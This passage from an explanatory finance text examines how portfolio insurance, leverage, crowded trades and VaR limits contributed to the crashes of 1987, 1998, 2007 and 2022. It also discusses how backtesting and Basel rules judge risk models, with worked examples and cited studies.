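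Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, think such studies are a poor guide to the market as a whole. In their theory, the effect of a sale on prices depends on its size relative to the pace at which large, independent trading decisions arrive. They estimate that this pace is about 225 times faster for the whole market than for a typical share. Selling 5% of the market's daily trading volume is therefore like selling 5% of a typical share's daily volume every day for 225 days. They measured the effect of sales on prices from about 400,000 orders for individual American shares in 2001–05 and scaled it up to the whole market.

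Portfolio insurers sold $13.75 billion of futures and shares over four days, or 0.63% of the market's value. The usual rule predicts that prices would fall by the same percentage. Kyle, who had worked on the staff of the Brady commission, and Obizhaeva predict a fall of 12–17%, depending on the period they use to estimate normal volume and volatility. The Dow fell by 32% from the Wednesday morning to its low on the Tuesday, so on their highest figure insurers account for about half of the crash. The formula's margin of error is wide, since it gives 46% for the crash of October 1929, when prices fell by 25%, and 0.6% for the "flash crash" of May 2010, when they fell by 5%. Even so, the result is evidence against the claim that the insurers' sales were far too small to matter.

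Evidence from other countries is a stronger objection to blaming portfolio insurance for the crash. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, compared 23 markets and found that 19 fell by more than 20% that month. The American fall was the fifth smallest in local currency. Countries with computer-directed trading had smaller falls on average, and the best predictor of a country's loss was how strongly its shares had responded to world markets before the crash. Asian markets outside Japan were falling steeply on 19 October before New York opened, so the insurers' sales that day cannot have started the decline in Asia.

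Those sales could still have contributed to falls elsewhere on the following days, and insurers had been selling since the Wednesday before. *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a survey of Japanese institutions by Shiller, Kon-Ya and Tsutsui, found that the drop in American prices was the main thing on investors' minds. If many countries were reacting to New York, Roll's 23 markets provide far fewer than 23 independent tests. His comparison makes it hard to believe that portfolio insurance was the whole cause, but it cannot show how far American shares would have fallen without such insurance.

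Shiller had also surveyed American investors just after the crash. Only 5.5% of the institutions said they used portfolio insurance, while about 10% of both institutions and wealthy individuals had a policy of selling after losses. Investors had sold when prices fell long before portfolio insurance existed. About a third of individuals and half of institutions had been thinking or talking about 1929 in the days before the crash. None of 605 individuals mentioned the takeover bill when asked what other news had mattered to them. Shiller concluded that people already expected a crash and took the first large falls as its beginning.

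This is good evidence of investors' mood, but a count of investors gives little information about how much each one sold. The ten largest sellers of futures on 19 October, many of them portfolio insurers, made about half of all sales other than those by market makers.

### Why hidden selling can do so much damage

Gennotte and Leland, in *Market Liquidity, Hedging and Crashes*, built a model in which fairly little hedging can produce a crash even though everyone behaves rationally. Investors in the model use prices to infer what others know. If they cannot tell that a price fall comes from hedging, they suspect bad news and lower their estimates of what shares are worth, so the market can absorb much less selling than traditional models imply.

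As a rough illustration, suppose that some funds' sales would lower prices by 2% on their own, and that each 1% fall makes insurers sell enough to lower prices by another 0.2%. If other investors know why the funds are selling and stay calm, the total fall is 2% ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 2.5%. If they suspect bad news instead, and their reaction to each 1% fall lowers prices by another 0.6%, the total is 2% ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 10%. If the reactions of insurers and other investors together reach 1% for each 1% fall, prices keep dropping until a different kind of buyer appears.

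The model weakens Leland's own argument that insurers had sold too little to matter. In the model, copied puts also have a disadvantage that Black and Scholes did not consider. When many funds buy real puts, their price rises and everyone can see that demand for protection is high. Funds that plan to copy a put reveal that demand only when they start selling. Miller and colleagues, who opposed any ban on portfolio insurance, wanted insurers' pending sales published faster.

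The selling by portfolio insurers in 1987 was only partly hidden. A week before the crash, the *Wall Street Journal* reported fears that portfolio insurance could turn a decline into a rout. But the traders who understood this best had a reason to sell before the insurers did, and long-term investors still did not know how much of the fall came from formula-driven selling.

### Trading halts and dearer crash protection

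The task force recommended halting trading during steep falls to give buyers time to arrive. It had some evidence from the Tuesday, when the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading at 12:15. The Dow rose by 125 points in the next 45 minutes, then lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures reopened. Miller and colleagues instead credited Tuesday's recovery to share buybacks and the Federal Reserve. Their explanation is plausible for the rest of the afternoon but fits the timing of the midday rise less well.

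American exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. A 7% fall stopped trading on four days in March 2020. Investors may, however, hurry to sell before a halt locks them in. Carlson describes this happening on 19 October 1987, after the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission said he might be interested in discussing a brief closure.

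Use of portfolio insurance shrank quickly after the crash. Investors who still wanted a floor had to buy protection from someone else, and the pricing of that protection changed. Traders compare option prices by implied volatility, the volatility at which the Black–Scholes formula gives the market price. Before October 1987, options on the S&P 500 had about the same implied volatility at every strike, as the formula assumes. Since then, puts that pay only after a large fall have had a much higher implied volatility than options with a strike near the current price.

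At a volatility of 20%, a three-month put that protects $100 million of shares against losses beyond the first 20% costs about $40,000. At 30%, a typical level for such a put when options near the current price imply 20%, it costs about $400,000. Traders kept using the formula but stopped entering the same volatility for every strike. Rubinstein thought the formula might be the most widely used in history among those involving probabilities (quoted in MacKenzie, 2003, *An Equation and Its Worlds*).

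The higher price of puts partly reflects a greater fear of crashes and partly compensates sellers for the risk that the insured funds overlooked in 1987. A bank that sells a put usually hedges it by selling shares or futures as the market falls, much as those funds did. If the price gaps down by 20% before the bank can sell, the bank takes the loss.

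## Borrowed money and crowded trades in 1998 and 2007

A fund that invests borrowed money may have to sell when prices fall, even without portfolio insurance, because its lenders can demand more collateral. Before borrowing, it has to decide how large a loss it must be able to survive. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund, used a VaR model to judge how much risk it could take. It lost more than 90% of its capital in 1998.

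### Small price gaps and large loans

LTCM began trading in February 1994. Its founder, John Meriwether, had led a celebrated group of bond traders at Salomon Brothers, and his partners included Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, both pioneers of option pricing. In a typical trade, the fund bought one asset, sold short a similar but more expensive one, and waited for the two prices to converge. For example, the newest 30-year US Treasury bond usually costs slightly more than the one issued before it because it is easier to sell. That premium shrinks once a newer bond is issued. A general change in interest rates affects both bonds about equally, so the trade loses money only if the price gap widens.

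These gaps are often less than a tenth of a percentage point of yield, so the fund needed leverage to earn much from them. MacKenzie's *Arbitrage*, a study based on interviews with LTCM's partners and their rivals, describes a $5 billion position in interest-rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones. LTCM put up only $100–125 million of its own capital. The $35 million profit was 0.7% of the position but 28–35% of the capital. A loss of 2.5% on the position would have used up all of that capital.

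LTCM's investors earned about 40% a year after fees in 1995 and 1996, and slightly less than 20% in 1997. At the end of 1997 LTCM returned $2.7 billion to them, which cut its capital to $4.8 billion, but it apparently kept its positions the same size. These figures come from the official American report on the episode, *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. LTCM then had assets of about $125 billion, or 26 times its capital. MacKenzie points out that the five largest American investment banks had an average leverage of 27 at the end of 1998.

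The partners limited risk by a different measure. Feridun (2005) reports in *Value at Risk* that they chose positions to maximise expected return while keeping the fund's estimated risk no higher than that of the American stock market. *Risk Budgeting* gives the resulting standard deviations as $45 million a day and $206 million a month. On capital of $4.8 billion, the daily figure implies an annual volatility of about 15%. The fund had told investors to expect 20%, and its actual volatility before the crisis was 11%, so the partners had some reason to think they were being cautious.

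### LTCM's losses in 1998

LTCM lost about 6% in May and 10% in June. On 7 July the owner of Salomon Brothers announced that it was closing Salomon's American arbitrage desk, which held many of the same trades as LTCM, and the bank quickly sold the desk's positions. On 17 August Russia defaulted on its domestic debt and devalued the rouble. LTCM had little money in Russia, but investors everywhere began to prefer the safest and most easily sold assets, which were often the ones LTCM had sold short. LTCM lost $550 million on 21 August.

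The last column of the table assumes that assets stayed at $125 billion. Sungard's *Case Study* (2006) is the source for the September figure.

| Date in 1998 | Capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | $4.8 billion | 26 |
| 31 July | $4.1 billion | 30 |
| 31 August | $2.3 billion | 54 |
| 22 September | $0.6 billion | 208 |

On 2 September Meriwether wrote to investors about the August losses and invited them to put in more money, since the price gaps were now unusually wide. The letter was on the internet within minutes. Other traders then expected LTCM to sell, and avoided whatever they thought it owned. The hurricane bonds it owned, which lose value if a hurricane strikes, fell 20% that day, though hurricanes had not become more likely.

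LTCM had also sold five-year options on share indices, because their prices implied a volatility of 20% or more when the S&P 500's actual volatility had been 10–13%. As the options rose in price, LTCM had to hand over collateral to the banks that had bought them. Few people were trading these options, so the banks had some freedom in choosing the price. A bank that expected LTCM to fail had a reason to choose a high one, because it would then get more collateral before the failure. LTCM lost about $1 billion on these options in September, nearly half of its losses that month.

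On 23 September, fourteen banks and securities firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks but contributed no money. The existing owners kept the remaining 10%, worth $400 million.

LTCM could have survived the same losses if it had kept the $2.7 billion it returned to investors nine months earlier. With $7.5 billion in capital and the same positions, its leverage in January would have been 17 to 1, and it would have had about $3.1 billion left after the losses. The extra capital might have meant that its owners earned a little less in a good year.

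### A loss of more than eight sigmas

Philippe Jorion reconstructed the fund's VaR from public information. With a monthly standard deviation of $206 million, the normal formula gives a one-month 99% VaR of $479 million. He put the August loss at about $1.7 billion, slightly below the official figure, or 8.3 standard deviations. A loss that large should occur less than once in a quadrillion years under a normal distribution, and about once in 230 years under the t distribution with three degrees of freedom from the section on tails. Fat tails alone therefore do not make the loss likely within a fund's first five years.

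Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, blames LTCM's failure on its reliance on short-term history and a concentration of similar risks. He also argues that LTCM was wrong to use the same correlations to choose its positions and to measure their risk.

A fund that picks the trades with the lowest estimated volatility is likely to borrow too much. Suppose that 100 spread trades all have a true volatility of 1% a month, and the fund estimates each one from 24 months of data, with a typical error of about 14%. By luck alone, the ten trades that look safest will have an average estimated volatility of about 0.75%. If the fund picks these ten and borrows up to its risk limit, it will hold about a third more than it should.

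A computer that searches for the best combination of trades makes the bias larger, because it also finds trades whose losses happened to cancel out in the sample. Take the portfolio with the lowest estimated volatility among *N* assets, using *T* independent observations of normal returns with a mean of zero. If *V* is the lowest variance that any combination could truly achieve, then on average

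estimated variance = *V* × (*T* − *N* + 1)/*T*

true variance = *V* × (*T* − 1)/(*T* − *N*)

With 50 assets and 100 weeks of data, the estimated variance averages 0.51*V* and the true variance 1.98*V*. The portfolio's volatility is therefore about twice what the fund reports, even though the market has not changed. With 500 weeks, the understatement is about 11%.

The peso problem makes matters worse, because a fund that ranks trades by return per unit of estimated risk will accumulate trades that lose heavily only in a crisis. Jorion compares such positions to selling options, and LTCM also sold actual options.

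According to Sungard, the correlation between bonds of different credit quality was 90–95% in the two years before the 1998 crisis and fell to 80% during it. For a fund that owns one bond and has sold short another of equal volatility, a fall in the correlation from 95% to 80% doubles the volatility of the combined position. The correlation had been as low as 75% in 1992, so a fund that looked back six years could have found a worse case.

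MacKenzie's interviews partly contradict the charge that LTCM relied on short-term history. LTCM estimated the correlations between its different trades from five years of data, found them to be 0.1 or lower, and raised them to about 0.3 as a precaution, but in the crisis the actual correlations reached about 0.7. LTCM had also raised the estimated volatility of individual trades and tested the portfolio against events such as a stock market crash.

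That jump in correlations was too small to explain the loss on its own. LTCM had 13 major positions. If they had been equal in size and risk, raising every correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 would have increased the fund's volatility by 43%, and the August loss would still have been a 5.8-sigma event. The individual trades must also have become far more volatile than the model allowed.

### The partners' explanation: too many copies

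LTCM's partners told MacKenzie that their success had attracted imitators. Banks and other hedge funds worked out LTCM's trades and bought the same assets, until together they held what he calls a "superportfolio". When some of them sold, they caused losses for the rest, who then sold too. This would explain why trades with no economic connection, such as those in Italian government bonds and in shares of the oil group Royal Dutch/Shell, all lost money at the same time.

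A general panic could also have caused losses on many of these trades, so MacKenzie looked for cases where the two explanations predict different outcomes, such as changes in the swap spread, the gap between the fixed rate on swaps and the yield on government bonds. A panic should widen the spread in every country, while forced sales by funds with LTCM's positions should widen it only where those funds had bet on it narrowing. The figures are in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

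| Country | Effect of a wider spread on LTCM | Rise in the spread from June–July to September 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Loss | 40 |
| United States | Loss | 23 |
| Japan | Roughly none | 7 |
| France | Gain | 6 |

Price data, available for nine of LTCM's 13 major positions, fit the partners' account well. All nine positions were consistent with forced sales, and five were inconsistent with a panic alone. When investors again fled to safe assets after the attacks of 11 September 2001, far less money was in these trades, and Meriwether's new fund roughly broke even that month.

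However, the price data came from that new fund, and the partners had an obvious interest in an explanation that depended on other people's behaviour. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets stressed LTCM's own size and the similarity of its bets. LTCM had invested in many countries, but in nearly all of them it was betting that gaps between risky and safe assets would narrow. In some futures markets it held more than 10% of outstanding contracts. The two accounts are compatible, because a large position is hard to exit whether one fund or twenty hold it.

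The partners also had a warning before the crisis. One of them, Eric Rosenfeld, agreed that opportunities had been becoming scarcer as competitors arrived. When more investors trade on the same price gap, the gap shrinks and past volatility often looks reassuringly low, but more people might have to sell. LTCM responded by returning capital and raising its leverage.

### Three bad days in August 2007

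In the week of 6 August 2007, several successful hedge funds that used computer models to trade shares suffered the worst losses in their history. Goldman Sachs made its statement about 25-sigma moves after that week. The hedge funds held roughly equal amounts of shares they owned and shares they had sold short, so a fall in the whole market should hardly have affected them, and the market moved little on the Tuesday and Wednesday.

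Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, could not see the funds' holdings, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. With *N* shares, the weight on share *i* is

−(1/*N*) × (yesterday's return on share *i* − yesterday's average return)

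The weights add up to zero, and the strategy makes money if the previous day's price movements partly reverse. Its average daily profit, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007 as more money went into similar strategies. Funds that wanted to maintain their returns had to borrow more. The last column of the table therefore shows results for a fund that holds $4 of shares and has sold short another $4 for each dollar of capital.

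| Date in August 2007 | Return with $1 bought and $1 sold short | Return with $4 bought and $4 sold short |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

A leveraged fund that kept its positions through all four days lost about 7%. One that halved them on Thursday evening lost 16%, and one that closed them that evening lost 25%. Most risk limits require funds to cut risk after a loss, which made losses larger that week. A manager could not have known on Thursday evening that holding on would turn out better, and another day like Thursday would have cost a fund that did so a further 11%.

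Khandani and Lo inferred that somebody had quickly sold one or more large portfolios of this kind on the Tuesday and Wednesday. The seller was most likely a bank's trading desk or a fund with several strategies that needed cash after losses on mortgages and other credit, and shares were easier to sell than mortgage securities. Unwinding the portfolios pushed down the shares that funds using such models had bought and pushed up the ones they had sold short, so similar funds lost money and began to sell as well. Prices largely recovered once the selling stopped, which suggests that bad news about the companies had not caused the fall.

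Khandani and Lo stress that the evidence is indirect, and no seller ever came forward. In a 2011 follow-up using data on individual trades, they found signs that funds had been reducing positions since July and that some market makers had withdrawn on 8 August. This makes it less likely that a single sudden sale explains all the losses, but it supports the view that crowding caused them.

The same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998. The trades that failed in 2007 were safe in 1998 because few leveraged funds held them yet, so testing them against 1998 prices would not have revealed the risk.

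### How a loss forces sales

Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin called this kind of danger "endogenous risk" in a 2003 paper of that name. Their example is London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed when it opened in 2000. Thousands of pedestrians walking independently would almost never step in time, but a slight sway makes people adjust their steps to keep their balance, which brings them into step and increases the sway. Most risk models assume that traders' own decisions do not affect price changes. This is a reasonable approximation until many traders have to respond to the same price change in the same way.

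Suppose a group of funds with $4 billion of capital together hold $100 billion of one bond. The bond's daily volatility is 0.1%, so their one-day 99% VaR is $233 million, or 5.8% of capital, which is also their limit. They estimate volatility with the RiskMetrics rule. Each $10 billion of sales lowers the price by 0.1% the next day. For simplicity, the funds sell at the price before that fall.

| Day | Fall in price | Capital | Volatility estimate | Holdings the limit allows | Sales |
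|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | $4.00 billion | 0.100% | $100 billion | – |
| 1 | 0.40% | $3.60 billion | 0.138% | $65.3 billion | $34.3 billion |
| 2 | 0.34% | $3.38 billion | 0.158% | $53.5 billion | $11.6 billion |
| 3 | 0.12% | $3.31 billion | 0.156% | $53.2 billion | $0.2 billion |

Bad news causes the fall of 0.40% on the first day. The funds' own sales add another 0.46%, leaving them with about half of their bonds. If they had followed a fixed leverage limit of 25 and ignored volatility, their sales would have added only 0.12%. If the market were thin and each $10 billion of sales lowered the price by 0.2%, the total fall would be 1.8%, and the funds would have to sell more than two-thirds of their holdings.

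Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen, in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009), distinguish two effects that reinforce each other. In a "loss spiral", falling prices reduce a fund's capital, so it sells. In a "margin spiral", lenders respond to the turmoil by lending less against the same asset. The haircut is the portion of an asset's value that a lender will not finance. For US government bonds it is usually about 2%, so each dollar of capital can support $50 of bonds. If the haircut doubles to 4%, the same dollar supports $25, and a fund that had borrowed the maximum has to sell half its bonds even if their price has not moved.

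This gives a rough way to decide how much to borrow. If a fund might lose a fraction *m* of its holdings' value in a crisis, and haircuts might rise to *h*, it can avoid forced sales only if

leverage ≤ 1/(*m* + *h*(1 − *m*))

In 1998 LTCM lost $4.4 billion, or 3.5% of its $125 billion of assets. With a loss *m* of 3.5% and a haircut *h* of 4%, the maximum leverage is about 14, roughly half of LTCM's actual leverage. This figure is only an illustration, because many of the losses came from swaps and options not counted in the $125 billion. LTCM had set money aside for higher haircuts, but it had not allowed for a large enough loss.

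*Portfolio Insurance, Portfolio Theory, Market Simulation, and Risks of Portfolio Leverage* (Jacobs and Levy, 2025) treats aversion to leverage as separate from aversion to volatility, so an investor can prefer the less indebted of two portfolios with the same volatility and expected return. This preference is sensible because only borrowers face margin calls.

### Whether VaR rules make banks sell

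Use of VaR spread quickly. Jorion reports that in a Basel Committee sample of banks and securities firms, the share that disclosed VaR figures rose from 5% in 1993 to 98% in 2001. After 1998, several critics argued that the spread of VaR had made markets more dangerous. If a rise in volatility pushes many banks past their VaR limits at once, they all sell, volatility rises again, and more banks reach their limits.

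In *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*, Jorion answers that capital requirements changed too slowly to do this. The Basel charge depends on a 60-day average of VaR, and VaR itself depends on at least a year of data. He calculated the charge for a fixed holding of American shares through 1998 and found that it rose gradually, peaking only at the end of November, when the crisis was over. The previous day's VaR can replace the average if it is high enough, but when VaR is estimated from 250 equally weighted days, that would take a price move of 46.5 standard deviations.

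He adds that banks did not hold the same positions. Among six large American banks, the average correlation between daily trading revenues was only 0.12 from January 1998 to March 2000. The banks also had much more capital than the rules required, and the rules did not apply to investment banks or hedge funds.

This argument is convincing as a defence of the capital charge, but it doesn't address other limits. Banks also give each trading desk a VaR limit, and a desk that reaches it may have to sell the same day. One trader complained to MacKenzie that managers at some investment banks enforced these limits mechanically. Lenders can also raise haircuts overnight. The revenue figures are weaker evidence than they look because they cover all of a bank's trading over 27 months, and two banks with very different businesses can still hold the same trade and both need to exit it in August.

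Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin tested the broader claim in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (2014). They found that large American financial firms had lower leverage when their VaR per dollar of assets was higher. In the crisis of 2007–09, VaR per dollar of assets rose sharply, but VaR as a share of capital changed much less because the firms cut their assets relative to capital. A firm with a fixed VaR limit would behave this way, but this does not prove that VaR caused the sales, since frightened lenders would have forced the same reduction on a bank with no model. Either cause would affect a fund that owns the same assets in much the same way.

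### British government bonds in September 2022

A pension fund that owes fixed payments decades from now can protect itself against changes in interest rates by owning long-term government bonds, called gilts in Britain. Many British funds could not afford all the gilts they needed while still holding shares, so they used "liability-driven investment" funds, which borrowed against gilts to buy more gilts.

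Such a fund might have £100 million of capital and £300 million of gilts, which is a leverage of 3. If a rise of one percentage point in yields cuts the price of the gilts by 20%, they are worth £240 million, the capital falls to £40 million and the leverage doubles to 6. To bring it back to 3, the fund must either find £40 million of new money or sell half its gilts. The pension funds that invest in it may be no poorer, because higher yields also reduce the present value of what they owe. But lenders want collateral within days, even though the pensions are due over decades.

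On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. In a letter to Parliament on 5 October, the Bank of England's deputy governor, Jon Cunliffe, compared the rise in gilt yields that followed with data going back to 2000. The yield on 30-year gilts rose by more than 0.35 percentage points on two days. Its rise over four days was more than twice the previous record, set during the rush for cash in March 2020, and more than three times as large as any other four-day rise in the data. A fund prepared for the previous record would have been ready for less than half of the 2022 rise.

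Forced sales helped push the rise so far beyond the record. By 28 September fund managers were warning the Bank that many funds were about to run out of capital. The Bank expected sales of at least £50 billion in a short time, in a market that usually traded about £12 billion a day. It announced that it would buy long-term gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by about one percentage point that day. It had bought £19.3 billion of gilts by mid-October.

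In March 2023 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended that these funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points, on top of what they need for everyday movements. The fund above, whose gilts lose about 20% of their value for each point that yields rise, could therefore have leverage of no more than about 2.

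## Checking the model against actual losses

Backtesting compares a bank's VaR forecast each evening with its actual gain or loss the next day. In the simplest test, the bank counts its exceptions, the days on which the loss exceeded the forecast, and compares the total with the expected number. A correct 99% VaR should produce 2.5 exceptions on average in a year of 250 trading days.

### What a year of exceptions can show

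If the days are independent and each has a probability *p* of an exception, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is

250! ÷ (*k*! × (250 − *k*)!) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*)

By this formula, a correct model has five or more exceptions about 11% of the time. If the true exception rate is 2%, double what it should be, the bank has four or fewer about 44% of the time. No single pass mark would work well, so the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) divided the results into three zones.

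| True exception rate | Green zone: 0–4 exceptions | Yellow zone: 5–9 | Red zone: 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19% | 80% |

Suppose a supervisor initially thinks a bank's true exception rate is equally likely to be 1%, which would make the model correct, or 2%. After a year in the green zone, the odds that the model is correct are only two to one. Reducing the chance of a mistake in either direction to 5% would take about 1,700 trading days, or nearly seven years. By then the bank would hold a different portfolio and probably use a different model.

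Backtesting finds large errors much faster than small ones. If the example portfolio's estimated volatility is 0.6% and its true volatility jumps to 3%, losses exceed the VaR on about one day in three, and the bank reaches the red zone in roughly six weeks. But the model could have passed every test before the jump.

The zones determine the multiplier in the capital rule. It is 3 in the green zone, rises from 3.4 to 3.85 across the yellow zone and is 4 in the red zone. The increase from 3 to roughly 3.4 is based on the normal curve. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the bank's figure is a 98% VaR, and on a normal curve a 99% VaR is about 1.14 times as large. For the example portfolio, with a ten-day VaR of $7.36 million, moving from the green zone to the red raises the capital charge from $22.1 million to $29.4 million.

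The Basel Committee did not want to penalise banks for bad luck, so a bank in the yellow zone can try to persuade its supervisor that the model is sound. In the red zone the increase is automatic, except in extraordinary cases, such as when a single sudden market shift causes many exceptions.

The count also depends on the definition of a loss. A bank's actual trading result includes fees and the profits from trades made during the day, which can hide a loss on the positions that the VaR covered. The bank can instead calculate what yesterday's portfolio would have gained or lost if its positions had not changed. The Committee urged banks to use both measures.

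### Exceptions that come in clusters

Two banks can each have four exceptions in a year, one with months between them and the other with all four in the same fortnight. Both are in the green zone, but the second bank has to absorb four large losses with no time to raise capital.

Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test compares the chance of an exception on the day after another exception with the chance on other days. With a correct model, both are 1%. Suppose a bank has five exceptions in 250 days, and two of them come the day after another. The estimated chances are 2 in 5 and 3 in 244. The test statistic is twice the increase in log-likelihood from allowing two rates instead of one. Here it is 9.9, which is above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

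A test that looks back only one day would miss the clustering if five exceptions came on every second day. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2004), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, measured the days between exceptions instead. With a correct 99% VaR, the average gap is 100 days, and the chance of an exception does not depend on how long ago the last one was. They warned that earlier methods had little power in samples of realistic size. No test for clustering can work on a bank with only one exception.

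### Too cautious before the crisis, too low during it

*How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) was the first detailed study of the models that banks actually used. At six large American banks between 1998 and 2000, VaR was generally too high, yet the losses that exceeded it came in clusters after Russia's default. A simple GARCH model, fitted only to each bank's past trading results, was at least as accurate as the bank's own model. In *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, Manganelli (2001) answered the title's question with "very inaccurate!" He noted that fee income made the forecasts look too cautious and that supervisors' penalties were lopsided, since a bank that overstates its VaR does not have to raise its multiplier.

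The pattern was more extreme in the next crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) studied five unnamed large American banks in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*. The table gives the share of days with an exception.

| Bank | Before June 2007 | From June 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0% | 5.1% |
| 5 | – | 2.7% |

Before the crisis, the banks' average VaR was roughly twice the loss they actually exceeded on 1% of days. Over both periods combined, the exception rate at four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%, so they would have passed a test of the count alone, even though their forecasts were too high in the calm years and far too low in the crisis. A test for clustering of exceptions rejected the forecasts of all five banks.

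The banks' models were slow to adjust because they used between one and five years of market data, and the newest data were on average about a month old. A GARCH model of each bank's daily trading results adjusted within days. It also had too many exceptions in the crisis, but it had fewer than the banks' own models, and its exceptions did not cluster. O'Brien and Szerszen don't recommend it as a replacement, since a model of the bank's total profit cannot identify which positions are dangerous. Its risk estimates also rose too much after single large losses, and at most of the banks it was slightly worse than the bank's own VaR at predicting the size of the next day's gain or loss.

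*Risk Management Failures* (Stulz, 2008) reports that UBS had no exceptions in 2006 and 29 in 2007, almost three times the number needed for the red zone. The 2006 result gave no sign of the danger in the bank's mortgage tranches.

Counting exceptions also ignores their size. The worst loss at bank 2 exceeded its forecast by about 38 times the bank's average VaR for the period, but it counts as only one exception. Stulz gives the example of a firm with a VaR of $100 million that exceeds it on one day in 100 and loses $10 billion that day. The firm's risk management would look excellent in every test based on the number of exceptions.

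### March 2020 and the regulators' relief

*Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that nine of the most important American banks had 57 exceptions in a single quarter when the pandemic reached financial markets, an average of 6.3 each. The banks' existing positions lost a total of $6.3 billion on the days with exceptions.

Abboud and colleagues at the Federal Reserve tested whether the models were to blame by applying standard methods to a portfolio split equally among shares, Treasuries and corporate bonds. The best GARCH model had six exceptions in the quarter, historical simulation had nine, and a GARCH model with week-old data and parameters from 2019 had eleven. The researchers concluded that unusual markets had caused the exceptions and that the banks' models had no serious fault.

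In the comparison, the banks' models did no worse than the usual alternatives. But all of these methods raise their forecasts only after prices have begun to move, so they could all fail for the same reason. The evidence that markets were more extreme in early 2020 than in 2008 is also weaker than it looks, because the study compares the S&P 500's worst day in early 2020, a fall of 12%, with the threshold for the worst 1% of days in 2007–09, a fall of 6%. The worst day of 2008 was a fall of 9%.

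Under the normal rules, the exceptions would have raised American banks' capital requirements by $3.3 billion, or about 9% of their total requirement for market risk. Regulators feared that banks would respond by lending and trading less. They first froze the multipliers at their December 2019 level, then permanently excluded all exceptions between 6 and 27 March. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) let banks offset the increase by reducing another capital charge. The PRA's *Temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) includes a worked example in which a bank goes from four exceptions to ten and its multiplier rises from 3 to 4, but its total requirement does not change.

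There was a good case for delay, because raising requirements in the middle of a crisis can force sales that make the crisis worse. The largest banks also made money overall that month, since profits on new trades exceeded losses on old positions. The case for deleting the exceptions is weaker, because three weeks in March provided more evidence about the models than years of calm, and regulators could have counted the exceptions after markets recovered.

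### Why calm years cannot separate good models from bad

Suppose the example portfolio's returns follow the t distribution with three degrees of freedom, but the bank models them with a normal curve that has the correct volatility. Losses then exceed its 99% VaR on 1.4% of days, and the bank is in the green zone in about 74% of years. Yet a 10-sigma loss is practically impossible under its model, when the t distribution produces one about every 19 years. The two curves differ mainly in the probability of losses too large to occur in most years.

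Danielsson and colleagues compared six common methods of calculating VaR. For each share and each day, they divided the highest 99% VaR by the lowest. If all the methods were equally good, the ratio should be close to 1. For large American financial companies from 1970 to 2012 it averaged 2.26, so a bank that chose the lowest figure instead of the highest would typically cut its VaR by more than half. The ratio rose sharply in crises. At the median company it peaked at 7.6, and the highest value in the sample was 71.

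No method consistently gave the highest or lowest forecast, so a supervisor could not solve the problem by banning one of them. *Risk Models–at–Risk* (Boucher, Daníelsson and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison on a century of Dow returns and found that the most cautious forecast could be four times the least cautious one, even in the quiet years after the Second World War. The paper proposed adding a buffer to each forecast, large enough that the model would have passed its earlier backtests. Estimating the buffer reasonably well took about ten years of data for every model used, and around 1929 and 2008 the buffer could be larger than the forecast itself.

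Widely different estimates from several models are a useful warning that at least some of the models are wrong. Agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because models fitted to prices from the same calm period will tend to produce similar estimates.

### Whether a large loss proves that risk management failed

René Stulz, a finance professor at Ohio State University, warns against judging a model by one disaster. He imagines that LTCM's partners knew the exact odds for 1998, a 99% chance of earning 25% and a 1% chance of losing 70%, which gave an expected return of 24%. If they took the bet and lost, their risk managers would have made no error. The owners and the board are responsible for deciding whether the bet was worth taking.

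Suppose the true chance of the loss was 25%. The expected return would have been only 1.25%, less than Treasury bills paid, and the risk managers would have made a disastrous mistake. The fund's loss would be the same in both cases. Stulz argues that outsiders can learn nothing about this kind of mistake from the loss, and have to examine what information the firm had when it took the risk, whether that information was flawed, and whether the firm used it properly.

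The test is good, but "nothing" is too strong. The loss is 25 times as likely in the second case as in the first, so by Bayes' rule someone who had given nine-to-one odds that the partners' estimate was right should now think it is probably wrong. Stulz is right that this does not settle whether the estimate was wrong, or identify any mistake in it.

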